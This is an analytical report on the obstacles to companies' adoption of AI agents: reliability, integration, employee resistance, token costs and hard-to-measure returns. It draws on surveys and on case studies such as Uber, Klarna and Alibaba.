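Most of the evidence on these obstacles comes from what people report. For example, 63 percent of banking leaders told KPMG that data readiness was a challenge. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* instead examines how businesses use Claude through software they have built themselves. Businesses automated the task in 77 percent of these uses, compared with about half on the ordinary chat website. The report's analysis suggests that complex work depends on giving the model the right context, and that some firms may need costly improvements to their data before they can supply it.

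That is a reasonable inference, but the data come from businesses that had already integrated Claude, so they don't measure how many others gave up because their records were disorganised. Anthropic also has an interest in customers blaming their data rather than its model.

Will Larson, who wrote about helping the company Imprint adopt AI, describes a further difficulty for larger companies. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2026), he says adoption requires knowledge of the problem, experience with AI tools and ordinary IT work. One or two people at a young company may cover all three, while a large company needs three departments to cooperate. This seems to conflict with McKinsey's finding that large companies scale agents faster, but a company in McKinsey's smaller group may well have the separate departments without the large company's budget.

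AI developers have started sending their own engineers to customers. OpenAI's "Forward Deployed Engineers" work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on tools that recommend how to apply pesticide, according to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their presence shows that the product doesn't work well without help, which could be because the model is unreliable or because it is hard to fit into the customer's work. Sending people to one customer is an expensive way to solve a problem that a better model would solve for everyone, so OpenAI presumably thinks that some of the problem lies with the customer. But the engineers also write tests and work around the model's mistakes.

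### What high performers do differently

McKinsey's survey provides some statistical support for reorganising work. Tinkoff and colleagues compared 92 "high performers" with 1,429 other respondents. High performers said that AI accounted for at least 5 percent of their organisation's operating profit and had brought it significant value. Nearly three quarters of them reported fundamentally redesigning workflows because of AI, up from 55 percent a year earlier. A quarter of the other respondents reported doing so. With 92 high performers, the margin of error is about nine points, so chance can't explain this gap. High performers were also more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most business functions.

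The same figures also show that redesign often isn't enough. Roughly 68 high performers and 357 other organisations had redesigned workflows, so only about 16 percent of those that redesigned were high performers. That is still about seven times the rate among organisations that hadn't, which was about 2 percent.

Companies may redesign work because an agent already performs well, so the sevenfold difference doesn't show that redesign causes success. If the invoice agent makes no mistakes for six months, the finance director has a good reason to drop the signature rule. A survey would then show redesign and high performance together, although the agent's reliability led to both.

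High performers are also more than twice as likely as other companies to spend over 15 percent of their technology budget on AI, and twice as likely to say that senior leaders are committed to it. Tara Balakrishnan of McKinsey says their advantage "cannot be reduced to budget". She may be right, but the published comparison doesn't match high performers with other companies that spend as much. The same person at each company also judged both the profits and the redesign, and a manager who is enthusiastic about AI may exaggerate them.

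Some of what high performers do well also helps them manage unreliable agents. They are more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output, and much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions. If the manufacturer has a person approve every invoice above $1,000, it both reorganises the work and limits the agent's mistakes. Even among high performers, no more than about a third were scaling agents in any one function, so their practices haven't removed every obstacle.

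Bank of New York is a similar case. Forrester considers it about as far ahead as any regulated company and says its staff are ready to manage highly autonomous agents, yet the bank still hasn't got the full value expected from agents. The same article says companies' readiness lags behind the technology and calls risk management the "real constraint", so readiness evidently includes being able to control agents.

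### Employees who resist

Redesigned work also depends on the people who have to do it. In the second quarter of 2026, 20 percent of large American companies told KPMG that employees were resisting agents, up from 5 percent a quarter earlier. The share citing extra workload or complexity as a reason rose from 28 to 51 percent, while the share citing insufficient training or support fell from 53 to 27 percent. But if KPMG asked for reasons only where there was resistance, the first-quarter figures for reasons come from about a dozen people, and the changes in them could easily be chance.

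Only 2 percent of technology leaders reported resistance, compared with 36 percent at asset managers and private equity firms. Of those investment firms, 19 percent were deploying agents, compared with 53 percent in KPMG's main survey. Resistance may have slowed deployment, or employees at these firms may distrust agents because they have seen so little of them.

A better model could ease the complaints about workload, but it could also make resistance worse. As the agent handles more invoices correctly, the clerks have more reason to fear for their jobs and less reason to tell anyone about the contractor whose invoices they hold back. Still, four in five companies in the main survey didn't report resistance, so resistance probably isn't what is slowing most of them down.

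### Lessons from steam and electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also worked on Princeton's reliability study, argue in AI as Normal Technology that AI spreads slowly partly because many barriers to adoption lie outside the models, so better models won't overcome them by themselves. Their example of an institution that has failed to modernise is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

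Their theory divides the spread of a technology into four stages: new methods, products built on them, early adoption by users, and adaptation by organisations and the law. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the same work, Narayanan describes what limits the speed of each stage. He says the gap between capability and reliability is one reason good models don't automatically become useful products, and that organisational change slows adaptation later. Under this theory, both reliability and reorganisation can delay the same company, which may have to wait for a dependable product and then spend years adapting to it.

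The two researchers also warn against mistaking access for use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Users hadn't reorganised anything, so at least some barriers that seem to come from people's slow-changing habits will disappear when a supplier improves its product.

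History offers better support for the theory. IMF (2025) reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam contributed to growth only after 1830, half a century after James Watt's engines went on sale. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to affect growth much. Factories later saw a similar delay with electricity. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the production line to follow the order of the work.

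An agent that enters invoices faster but leaves the twelve-day wait unchanged is like the single big motor. The precedent shows that a technology can take decades to pay off even when it works, so slow adoption doesn't prove that agents are unreliable. It doesn't show that agents work well enough either, because owners who rearranged their factories could count on a motor to do the same thing every day. Software is also quicker to rearrange than a factory, and agents can do some of the work themselves. Amodei gave Patel the example of a company that has to rewrite an old program before it can use a new tool. He said the model can do the rewriting, but someone has to tell it to, and that takes time.

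Economists call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose the manufacturer spends $300,000 in the first year on connecting systems, cleaning up records and training clerks, then saves $150,000 in each later year. In the first year it spends more to pay the same number of invoices, so its measured productivity falls. It breaks even at the end of the third year and gains after that. The cleaned-up records and new routines are valuable assets, but accountants mostly record the spending on them as an ordinary expense, which makes the early years look worse than they are. However, a useless technology would produce the same early losses, so nobody can tell the two cases apart until the gains arrive or fail to arrive.

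### Agents that can't learn on the job

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, thinks this kind of explanation blames companies for a weakness of the models. He says large companies haven't transformed their work with AI because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because managers are too set in their ways. He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his podcast. He had no old systems to connect and no committee to persuade, and he badly wanted the tools to work, but he rated the results five out of ten and still hires people for the job.

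Patel thinks the problem is that models lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving with experience. Over several months, a human editor learns what Patel likes and what his audience watches. A model may pick up some of this during a session, but it loses most of it when the session ends. He thinks written instructions don't solve this, just as a beginner couldn't learn the saxophone by reading the previous student's notes.

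Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, goes further and calls slow diffusion an excuse for models that can't yet do the work. He argues that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and they sometimes choose badly. An AI with human abilities should be much easier to take on, since it could read all of a company's files in minutes and the company could copy one it already trusted. He quotes Steven Byrnes, another writer on AI, who asks how skilled immigrants manage to join an unfamiliar economy so quickly and says an equally able AI could do the same.

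The comparison works well for some of the manufacturer's problems. Nobody cleans up the supplier list before a new clerk starts. She finds the two bank accounts, asks a colleague, and within a few months knows about the contractor as well. An agent that learned the same way wouldn't need the company to write everything down first. The comparison works less well for access rights, because the manufacturer has long experience of giving clerks logins, dividing duties between them and holding them responsible for fraud, but has to work all of this out afresh for an agent.

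Amodei's main reply is that companies adopt even an easy product at very different speeds. Any developer can start using Claude Code with almost no setup. Yet he says start-ups adopt such products many months before a big food company does, because the big company needs approval from its lawyers and its security and compliance staff, and its leaders have to explain the purchase to managers below them. Since both get the same product, its errors alone can't explain the delay. But Amodei, who is selling the product, also says many large companies shorten their usual purchasing process because Claude Code is so productive. That supports Patel's case, because it suggests that organisational delays shrink when a company wants a product enough.

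Amodei and Patel also disagree about what coding shows. Amodei says users of coding agents rarely complain that the agent is new to the company. Patel replies that a codebase is a written record of the work, so an agent can read much of what a new programmer would have to learn, and that few other jobs have such a record. If Patel is right, agents spread first in programming partly because programmers already had their records in order, which fits the view that poor data slows adoption elsewhere.

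Notes may be good enough for many other jobs. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that context plus a stored memory can replace learning inside the model for most practical purposes. This is plausible for invoices, since the rule about the contractor fits in one sentence, but less so for a video editor's sense of when a pause has gone on too long. So Patel's obstacle is probably more serious for whole jobs than for the narrower tasks companies usually give agents.

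Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In August 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still treated it as a future development. Continual learning would remove one obstacle to adoption, but Patel added that it would also give companies a new reason to hesitate. An agent that had spent months learning a company's habits would be as hard to replace as an experienced employee, so its supplier could charge a lot more. Suppliers might also withhold their best models from companies that refused to share their work as training data.

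### When missing context looks like unreliability

Suppose the invoice agent pays the contractor before the site manager has seen the work. The finance team will record an error, and after several of these it will call the agent unreliable. But a new clerk who hadn't been told to wait for the site manager would have made the same mistake. To find out whether the missing rule or the model caused the error, the company can give the agent the rule and run the invoice again several times. If the error keeps coming back, the model is the cause.

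Agents do make mistakes even when they have all the facts. In the simulated shop that Ritchie and colleagues built, GPT-5 missed a refund request even though the ticket contained everything it needed. Better records or six months of experience in the job wouldn't have helped.

Other errors would disappear with either a better model or better records. In the same simulation, the shop could have prevented the failed search for "Vortex Labs" by buying a stronger model or by correcting the name in its database. If models improved enough, they could become what the Carnegie Endowment says some researchers predict, a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company much as a new employee does. Such an agent would need little integration beyond access rights, but it would still have to wait twelve days for the department head's signature.

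Integration can also make an agent more reliable. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Varun Shenoy says that real work supplies the corrections and results needed to test an agent. Long Lake, for instance, turns its measures of improvement into weekly tests that catch new mistakes. But employees have to use the agent first, and it takes work to connect it to familiar systems and teach them directly. A company that waits until an agent can handle its invoices reliably may wait a long time, because the agent's developer has never seen them.

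All this makes it hard to tell how much each cause contributes. Suppose the invoice agent makes 200 errors a month. A better model is the only fix for 50 of them, better records are the only fix for 70, and either would fix the other 80. If the company upgrades the model first, errors fall by 130 and it concludes that unreliability caused 65 percent of the trouble. If it cleans up its records first, errors fall by 150 and it concludes that bad data caused 75 percent.

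## Running costs and uncertain returns

A company may hold back an agent because it costs too much to run, because it earns too little, or because nobody can tell what it earns. Managers often describe all three problems as "no return on investment", but a cheaper model would only lower the bill, which doesn't help if nobody needs the agent's work. So far, high running costs have mostly held back companies whose employees already use agents heavily. Weak returns are much more common, but many result from the cost of reviewing agents' work and from unfinished integration.

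### Bills that outgrew the budget

Uber had spent its entire 2026 budget for Claude Code by April, Stanciuc reports in *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending* (2026). The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 roughly estimates the four-month bill at $24 million in *Uber工程师过度使用AI编程工具导致4个月耗尽全年预算* (2026), assuming 6,000 engineers at $1,000 a month each. At that rate, a full year would cost $72 million, about 2 percent of the $3.4 billion Uber spent on research and development in 2025. The bill was far above plan but small compared with the cost of the engineers. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the founder of another company similarly compares token spending of $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year, with an engineer's pay of $200,000 to $400,000.

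*四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (江瀚视野, 2026) reports that Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each coding tool, with exceptions on request. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reports that Uber also made agents cheaper to use by sending small tasks to less expensive models and showing engineers what a session is costing as they work. Its AI spending has stayed level since April, while weekly requests to agents have reached 9.4 times their February level. On the same model, the cost per request has fallen 34 percent from its April peak. With spending level, that drop would pay for only about 50 percent more requests, so most of the growth must have come before April or gone to cheaper models.

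Uber's cap is good evidence that running costs can limit how widely companies use agents, because Uber's engineers wanted to use them more than the company would pay for. But Uber loosened that limit within months through better engineering.

Other companies have cut back. TechCrunch's *The token bill comes due* (2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew its developers' Claude Code licences months after granting them. Meta and AT&T also cap employees' use, according to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026). In the most extreme case, an unnamed company that set no limits spent $500 million on Claude in one month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 赵's *企业AI账单失控*.

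These cases aren't typical, since only about one in ten of McKinsey's respondents said costs had limited their use of agents. Tinkoff and colleagues found that high performers reported cost limits about three times as often as others for coding agents, but about equally often for other tools. Cost seems to become a limit once an agent is useful enough that people want more of it.

Some companies may cut back mainly because the bill surprised them. KPMG found in spring 2026 that only 26 percent of large American companies could fully see what their AI cost to run in real time, and 36 percent had direct controls on token use. In KPMG's separate industry samples, 54 percent of technology leaders said their costs were fully visible, compared with 31 percent in banking and 4 percent in asset management and private equity. A company that learns the cost only from the invoice may overspend and then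 cap use, even if most of that use was worth paying for.

### Why bills rise as prices fall

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Use has grown faster. AIChief cites Nicholas Arcolano of Jellyfish, a company that analyses software teams' work, who says consumption per developer rose about 18.6 times in nine months. If token prices fell at Epoch's rate, they would drop by a factor of 13^0.75 ≈ 6.8 over the same period, and a developer's bill would still rise

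18.6 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 2.7 times

Few developers get the full price cut, because they move to the newest model instead of paying less for last year's capabilities. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the McKinsey survey, says that complex reasoning and programming with agents benefit most from the most advanced models.

Agents also read far more text than chatbots do. Before each step, the model normally reads everything that has happened so far in the session. If each step adds s tokens, a task of n steps makes the model read

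s × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

tokens in total. At 2,000 tokens a step, ten steps require 110,000 tokens and a hundred steps require 10.1 million, so a task ten times as long needs 92 times as much reading. This is why it helps that Uber caps interactive sessions at 400,000 tokens. Suppliers also charge much less for text that the model has read recently and stored in a cache. Uber extended the life of its cache from five minutes to an hour, because engineers often left sessions idle for longer than five minutes.

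Unreliability also raises running costs. If each run costs a and succeeds with probability p, a company that repeats the run until it succeeds pays a/p on average. An agent that succeeds half the time therefore costs twice as much per finished task as per run.

Cheaper tokens won't make every agent profitable. In the failed refund pilot, a 13-fold price cut would lower the running cost from 50 cents a request to about 4 cents. The shop would save $460 a month but still lose $540 a month.

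### Productive employees, unchanged profits

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80 percent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although large companies had scaled many more agents in the meantime.

Both figures can be right. Suppose a company makes $100 million in operating profit and pays its office staff $200 million. If AI saves each of them two hours in a 40-hour week, the time is worth $10 million, or 10 percent of profit. But profit rises only if the company employs fewer people for the same work or sells what they produce in the extra time, not if they spend it writing longer reports.

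Profits from AI could be growing even though the share of companies reporting any effect has stayed at 37 percent, because that share doesn't measure the size of the effect. It also covers all kinds of AI, not just agents. Respondents most often reported cost savings in supply chain management (41 percent of those using AI there), followed by service operations and manufacturing. Companies most often scale agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, so many of the reported savings may have come from other kinds of AI.

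*Firm Data on AI* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, also reports small effects. It draws on surveys of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. The samples were more representative than McKinsey's, but companies did not have capable agents for most of the three years before the survey.

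Results from other surveys vary widely depending on what counts as a return. *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) covers Gartner's finding about productivity and savings goals. *Agentic AI Governance Gaps Risk $206.5B in Spend* (Blake, 2026) reports a much higher figure from the consultancy BCG.

| Reported result | Share (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
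| Organisation met its goals for AI productivity and savings | 3 | Gartner, in Moore |
| AI brought significant value and at least 5 percent of operating profit | 6 | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| AI contributed to operating profit | 37 | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Company gets meaningful value from AI | Nearly 50 | BCG, in Blake |
| AI improved the respondent's own productivity | 80 | Tinkoff and colleagues |

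Gartner's figure depends on how ambitious the goals were, since a company that aimed to save 30 percent and saved 15 counts as missing its goal. *Only 3% of Organizations Hit AI ROI Goals, Gartner Finds* (Blake, 2026) reports that 85 percent of organisations in the same research planned to spend more on AI in 2027. BCG's figure rose tenfold from about 5 percent in 2025, in a year when McKinsey found no change. The rise probably reflects a different question or sample more than a sudden improvement in returns.

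### The 95 percent claim

The best-known evidence of weak returns is also some of the poorest. *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), an August 2025 article in Fortune, reported that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, later compared the headline with the project's own numbers. Sixty percent of the organisations had investigated custom AI tools, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had successfully put one into production. Most of the organisations had therefore not run a pilot, and about a quarter of those that had run one succeeded.

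To count as a success, a tool had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months. A tool that only broke even, or was on course to pay for itself the following year, counted as a failure. The manufacturer's invoice agent, which breaks even after three years, would have counted as one too. Kevin Werbach of the Wharton business school says in Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) that "unsuccessful" in the report doesn't mean zero return. He wants NANDA to release its full data or retract the report.

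The sample was 52 interviews and 153 survey responses, but Wiblin believes the 5 percent comes from the interviews alone, which would make it two or three companies. If it was three out of 52, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 percent. Wiblin's corrected success rate is just as uncertain, because three successes in about ten pilots are compatible with a true rate of 7 to 65 percent. Some of the other pilots may also have been unfinished.

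NANDA's 5 percent figure covers custom tools for specific tasks, which Wiblin says ran on models from 2024. It leaves out ordinary chatbots, which employees at more than 90 percent of the companies used regularly. The figure is therefore weak evidence about today's agents. The companies' main reason for not taking pilots further was unwillingness to adopt new tools, but NANDA blamed tools that don't learn or remember, and recommended agent frameworks of the kind its own researchers were building. NANDA may be right about learning, since Patel reached a similar diagnosis by trying to use the models himself, but its numbers do little to support the idea.

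### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. It cited rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. Gartner's announcement gives no calculation for the 40 percent figure. It does include a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but they were asked how much their organisations had invested in agents. Of those polled, 19 percent said their organisations had invested significantly and 42 percent said conservatively.

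S&P found a similar cancellation rate for AI proofs of concept in general, so Gartner's forecast of cancellations, even if it comes true, won't show that agents are unusually prone to failure. According to Blake, Gartner also expects spending on agents to grow by 139 percent in 2026, so it evidently doesn't think the cancellations will stop adoption.

DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026) reports that Gartner was still presenting the forecast in August 2026. In May, Gartner (2026) also predicted that 40 percent of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps discovered only after incidents in production. This resembles the earlier forecast but counts companies instead of projects, and a company could meet the condition just by requiring approval for one agent's actions. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Gartner* reports a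 third forecast, that by 2028 70 percent of enterprises will abandon agents built for them by suppliers' engineers, mainly because costs will climb and the enterprises won't be able to develop the systems further once the contract ends.

### Returns that nobody can measure

A company can see an agent's bill every month but may be unable to find the gain in its accounts. Suppose an agent raises quarterly profit by 2 percent, while profit varies by about 10 percent from quarter to quarter for other reasons. To detect the gain by comparing average profit before and after adoption, the company would need about 190 quarters on each side, or nearly a century of accounts in total. A much better test would be to give the agent to half its teams, chosen at random, and compare their results with the other half's.

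This problem probably lowers the number of companies that report a return. A manager can't credit AI with 5 percent of operating profit without a way to estimate it, and McKinsey's high performers were twice as likely as others to have a defined process for measuring impact. Some of the other companies may be earning as much from AI without knowing it.

Returns are hard to measure even in programming, where records are good. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026) summarises Jellyfish data in which the heaviest users of AI produced twice as much as other developers but used ten times the resources. Heavy use can still lower the cost of each change once pay is included. Suppose a programmer who earns $25,000 a month spends $200 on tokens and completes ten changes, while a colleague on the same pay spends $2,000 and completes twenty. The first programmer's changes cost $2,520 each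 and the colleague's cost $1,350.

The comparison relies on two uncertain assumptions: that the extra changes are as useful as the others, and that heavy use of AI made the colleague faster. InternetUA also cites a Faros AI survey in which programmers' output and the errors in their code rose together. Arcolano says the payoff depends on the business value of the finished code, which most companies still can't measure.

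Poor measurement can also speed up adoption. Companies that treat AI use as proof of value can expand faster than their returns justify, then cut back when the finance department asks for evidence. In spring 2026, 41 percent of the leaders KPMG surveyed said they would consider "token-maxxing", which rewards employees for using more tokens. Amazon has scrapped a leaderboard that ranked employees by their AI use, according to Constantin.

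### When a working agent doesn't pay

Weak returns often result from other problems. The refund pilot lost money because a clerk had to check every decision, and the invoice agent saved ten minutes on an invoice that still waited twelve days for a signature. In a Gartner (2025) survey of marketing technology leaders, 45 percent of those piloting or using agents said suppliers' agents fell short of the promised business performance. Half of all the leaders surveyed said their organisations lacked the technical systems and data that agents need. Either poor agents or poor preparation could explain the disappointment.

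Gartner made the same connection when it explained its cancellation forecast. Its analyst Anushree Verma said most proposed agents lacked significant value because "current models don't have the maturity and agency" to achieve complex goals alone. If she is right, "unclear business value" partly means that the agents aren't good enough, so it isn't a competing explanation to unreliability.

A company can separate cost problems from reliability problems by asking whether a flawless agent would save more than it costs. If the agent saves $2.50 per request and the supplier charges a fixed $1,500 a month, a shop needs 600 requests a month to break even. The refund shop, with 1,000 requests, would come out ahead, but a shop with 300 would lose $750 a month however accurate the agent is. Fixed costs like this may help explain why scaling of agents has barely increased among smaller companies but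 has grown quickly among large ones.

Even an agent that works perfectly can be the wrong tool for a task. Verma said that many of the uses suppliers describe as agentic don't need an agent. If 90 percent of the manufacturer's invoices match their orders exactly, a simple program can approve those for almost nothing, and the agent is worth paying for only on the remaining 10 percent.

Agents sometimes do good work that nobody wanted, and making them more accurate wouldn't solve that problem. Vincent Gusdorf of Moody's Ratings says "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At Uber, agents now submit more than 70 percent of code changes, so the company clearly finds them reliable enough to use. Yet its president, Andrew Macdonald, said earlier in 2026 that he couldn't yet see a link between higher AI spending and successful features, according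 to Stanciuc.

Competition can remove the profit from using an agent even when the agent does useful work. If every online shop uses one to save $2.50 on each refund, most of the saving will probably reach customers through lower prices. No shop will then report much extra profit from its agent, but a shop without one will have higher costs than its rivals.

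## Comparisons that separate the explanations

Agents have spread furthest in programming, where mistakes are easy to find and undo, as we'd expect if reliability were the main obstacle. But leading organisations use them four times as often in new software projects as in old ones, even though the same models are available for both. Comparisons like these can help separate explanations that a single failed pilot can't distinguish. The separation is only rough, because programming differs from customer service in many ways besides how easy it is to catch a mistake.

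The table shows what we'd expect to see if each kind of obstacle were the main one.

| Comparison | Reliability and checking | Integration and reorganisation | Running costs and returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between tasks | Agents spread first where errors are cheap to find and undo | Agents spread first where records and tools are in order | Agents spread first where labour is expensive or volume is high |
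| Between firms with the same models | Little difference | Firms with spare engineers lead | Firms with more work to automate lead |
| Before and after a better model | Adoption jumps | Adoption rises gradually | Adoption follows prices |
| Between industries | Those with costly errors and strict rules lag | Those with old systems lag | Those with high wages lead |

### Programming

Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly 50 percent of the actions agents took through its service for developers, while no other field made up more than a few percent. Programming also accounts for half of the model tokens classified by use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many suppliers, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026).

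Both measures probably exaggerate programming's lead, because they count activity instead of finished tasks. If a coding task takes 100 actions and a refund takes five, coding would account for 95 percent of actions even if agents completed equal numbers of each. Counting projects avoids this problem. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and found traces of coding agents in 22 to 29 percent of them by late February 2026. In a sizeable share of projects, agents contributed to more than 5 percent of the changes, so not all of this use was casual experimenting.

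Easy checking is a good explanation for this. When a programmer asks an agent to move an old program into a new language, the old program's tests can show whether the new version behaves the same way. If it doesn't, the programmer can discard the change because version control keeps every earlier version of the code, whereas a company can't undo a support agent's insult to a customer.

The rival explanations also predict that programming would come first. Patel argued that a codebase is already a written record of the work. Programmers earn a lot, so their time is worth saving, and they can often install a new tool without help from another department. The people who build agents are programmers too, and they began with work they understood.

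### Customer service

Customer service is a useful contrast because the work is repetitive and plentiful, but mistakes reach customers immediately. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known case of a company that seemed to automate too much. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of the company's customer service chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 people. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality, according to Gizmodo. Klarna started hiring people for customer support again.

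The reversal was much smaller than this suggests. Fortune (2025) reported that the new scheme had two freelance workers. Klarna called the scheme "not a step back from automation", according to Mousico's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*. By early 2026 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees, although some of the increase may have come from more customers. In November it gave a small group of users a new assistant for shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*. Klarna has therefore kept extending its use of AI while bringing back some people.

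Mistakes may not have been the problem, either. Fortune quotes Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried the assistant in 2024 and found it underwhelming because it recited documents and quickly passed him to a person. But he praised it for not making things up. An assistant that does so little is fairly easy to keep reliable. If his experience was typical, Klarna's customers were unhappy because the assistant couldn't do enough for them.

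Alibaba provides much better evidence, because it ran a randomised experiment. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it. In August 2024, 302 customer service workers on its shopping site Taobao supervised an agent that handled standard problems, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. Chats became shorter with the agent, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. But ratings fell substantially for the kinds of chat the agent could take.

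Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended. It is unlikely to have analysed 680,676 chats overnight, so it had probably decided on the rollout beforehand. The agent's weaknesses limited its work but didn't stop the company from adopting it. Fewer than 10 percent of chats were standard enough for the agent, and a worker was still responsible for each of those. This is what we'd expect if unreliability affects how widely and independently companies use agents more than whether they adopt them.

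The experiment also shows why mistakes in customer service are hard to undo. When a worker took over because a problem was beyond the agent's abilities, service quality did not fall. When the system called workers in because the customer was already frustrated, they were less successful, sent fewer messages, and did less to find a solution. A code reviewer can prevent nearly all of the harm from an error by catching it before release, but a customer in a chat has already lost patience by the time a worker fixes the problem.

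Pay may have contributed to the workers' low effort. Alibaba paid for these chats by number alone, while it also paid a quality bonus for other chats. But the pay difference can't explain why workers tried less hard with frustrated customers than with technical problems. The agent also helped with chats outside its own, because the workers who supervised it gave more attention to the chats it couldn't handle.

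L'Oréal has kept people in charge in a similar way. An adviser there used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code and now types a request, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Awkward software was a reason to adopt AI here, whereas under the integration explanation it is an obstacle. Customers of two L'Oréal brands, YSL Beauty and Kiehl's, can also use AI to track orders and get answers, and mistakes in those tasks usually cost much less than a wrong payment.

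### The puzzle of knowledge management

In McKinsey's survey, software engineering is not far ahead of other departments in scaling agents, as we would expect it to be if companies used agents mainly where they could test the results. The table gives the share of organisations scaling agents in each business function, as listed in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

| Business function | Scaling agents (%) |
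|---|---|
| IT | 12 |
| Knowledge management | 11 |
| Software engineering | 10 |
| Service operations | 9 |
| Product or service development | 9 |
| Marketing and sales | 8 |
| Human resources | 7 |
| Risk, legal and compliance | 5 |
| Strategy and corporate finance | 5 |
| Supply chain or inventory management | 5 |
| Manufacturing | 3 |

Knowledge management means organising what a company knows so that employees can find it. An agent might search thousands of old contracts and summarise their terms on late deliveries. No automatic test can show that the summary is right, and an employee may not notice that it leaves out an important clause.

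Part of the puzzle comes from how McKinsey calculated the figures. They are shares of all organisations in the survey, so a company that writes no software counts as not scaling agents in software engineering. Among technology companies, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 31 percent were scaling agents in software engineering and 19 percent in knowledge management. Technology companies made up about 12 percent of respondents, so the rate for software engineering at all other companies was roughly

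(10 − 0.12 × 31) ÷ 0.88 ≈ 7 percent

compared with about 10 percent for knowledge management. These are rough figures, because the calculation ignores McKinsey's weighting by country. If three in ten of the other companies had no software engineers, the two rates would be about equal among companies that could use agents for both.

The survey results also depend on how the question is worded. When McKinsey asked about software coding agents by name, about 20 percent of respondents said their organisations were scaling them, twice the figure for agents in software engineering. Some respondents probably don't think of a coding assistant as an agent, and others may use one in the IT department rather than in software engineering. Programming is well ahead of knowledge management in scaling agents if the 20 percent figure is used.

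Still, 11 percent is high for work that is so hard to check. The most likely reason is that agents in knowledge management usually only read documents, and an employee reads the answer before acting on it. The employee can check the source document only when the answer matters, so the company doesn't need separate reviewers. Companies seem to consider how much harm an error can do before anyone sees it, as well as whether a test could catch it.

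The bottom of the table only partly fits this explanation. Errors in legal work and corporate finance can be very expensive, and agents are rare there. But agents are more common in human resources than in supply chain management, even though unfairly rejecting a job applicant can lead to a lawsuit. The returns explanation fits less well, because agents are rare in supply chain management and manufacturing even though companies report savings from AI there. Programs that forecast demand, for example, may already be doing the profitable work.

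### Same models, different results

Large companies have scaled agents much faster than small ones that can buy the same models, which counts against model reliability as the whole explanation. Reliability could still be part of the explanation if making an agent reliable has a large fixed cost. Suppose a company has to spend $200,000 a year on engineers who write tests, limit permissions and watch for failures, and the agent saves $2.50 per refund. The company needs 80,000 refunds a year to break even. Our shop handles 1,000 a week, or 52,000 a year, so it would lose money making the agent reliable. A chain with ten times as many refunds would save $1.1 million a year after paying the engineers.

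If this is right, better models should help small companies catch up, because a more reliable model needs less engineering. But the share of smaller organisations scaling agents barely moved in a year when models became more accurate. Perhaps the models didn't improve enough, or perhaps most of the fixed cost comes from connecting systems, and a better model reduces that cost less.

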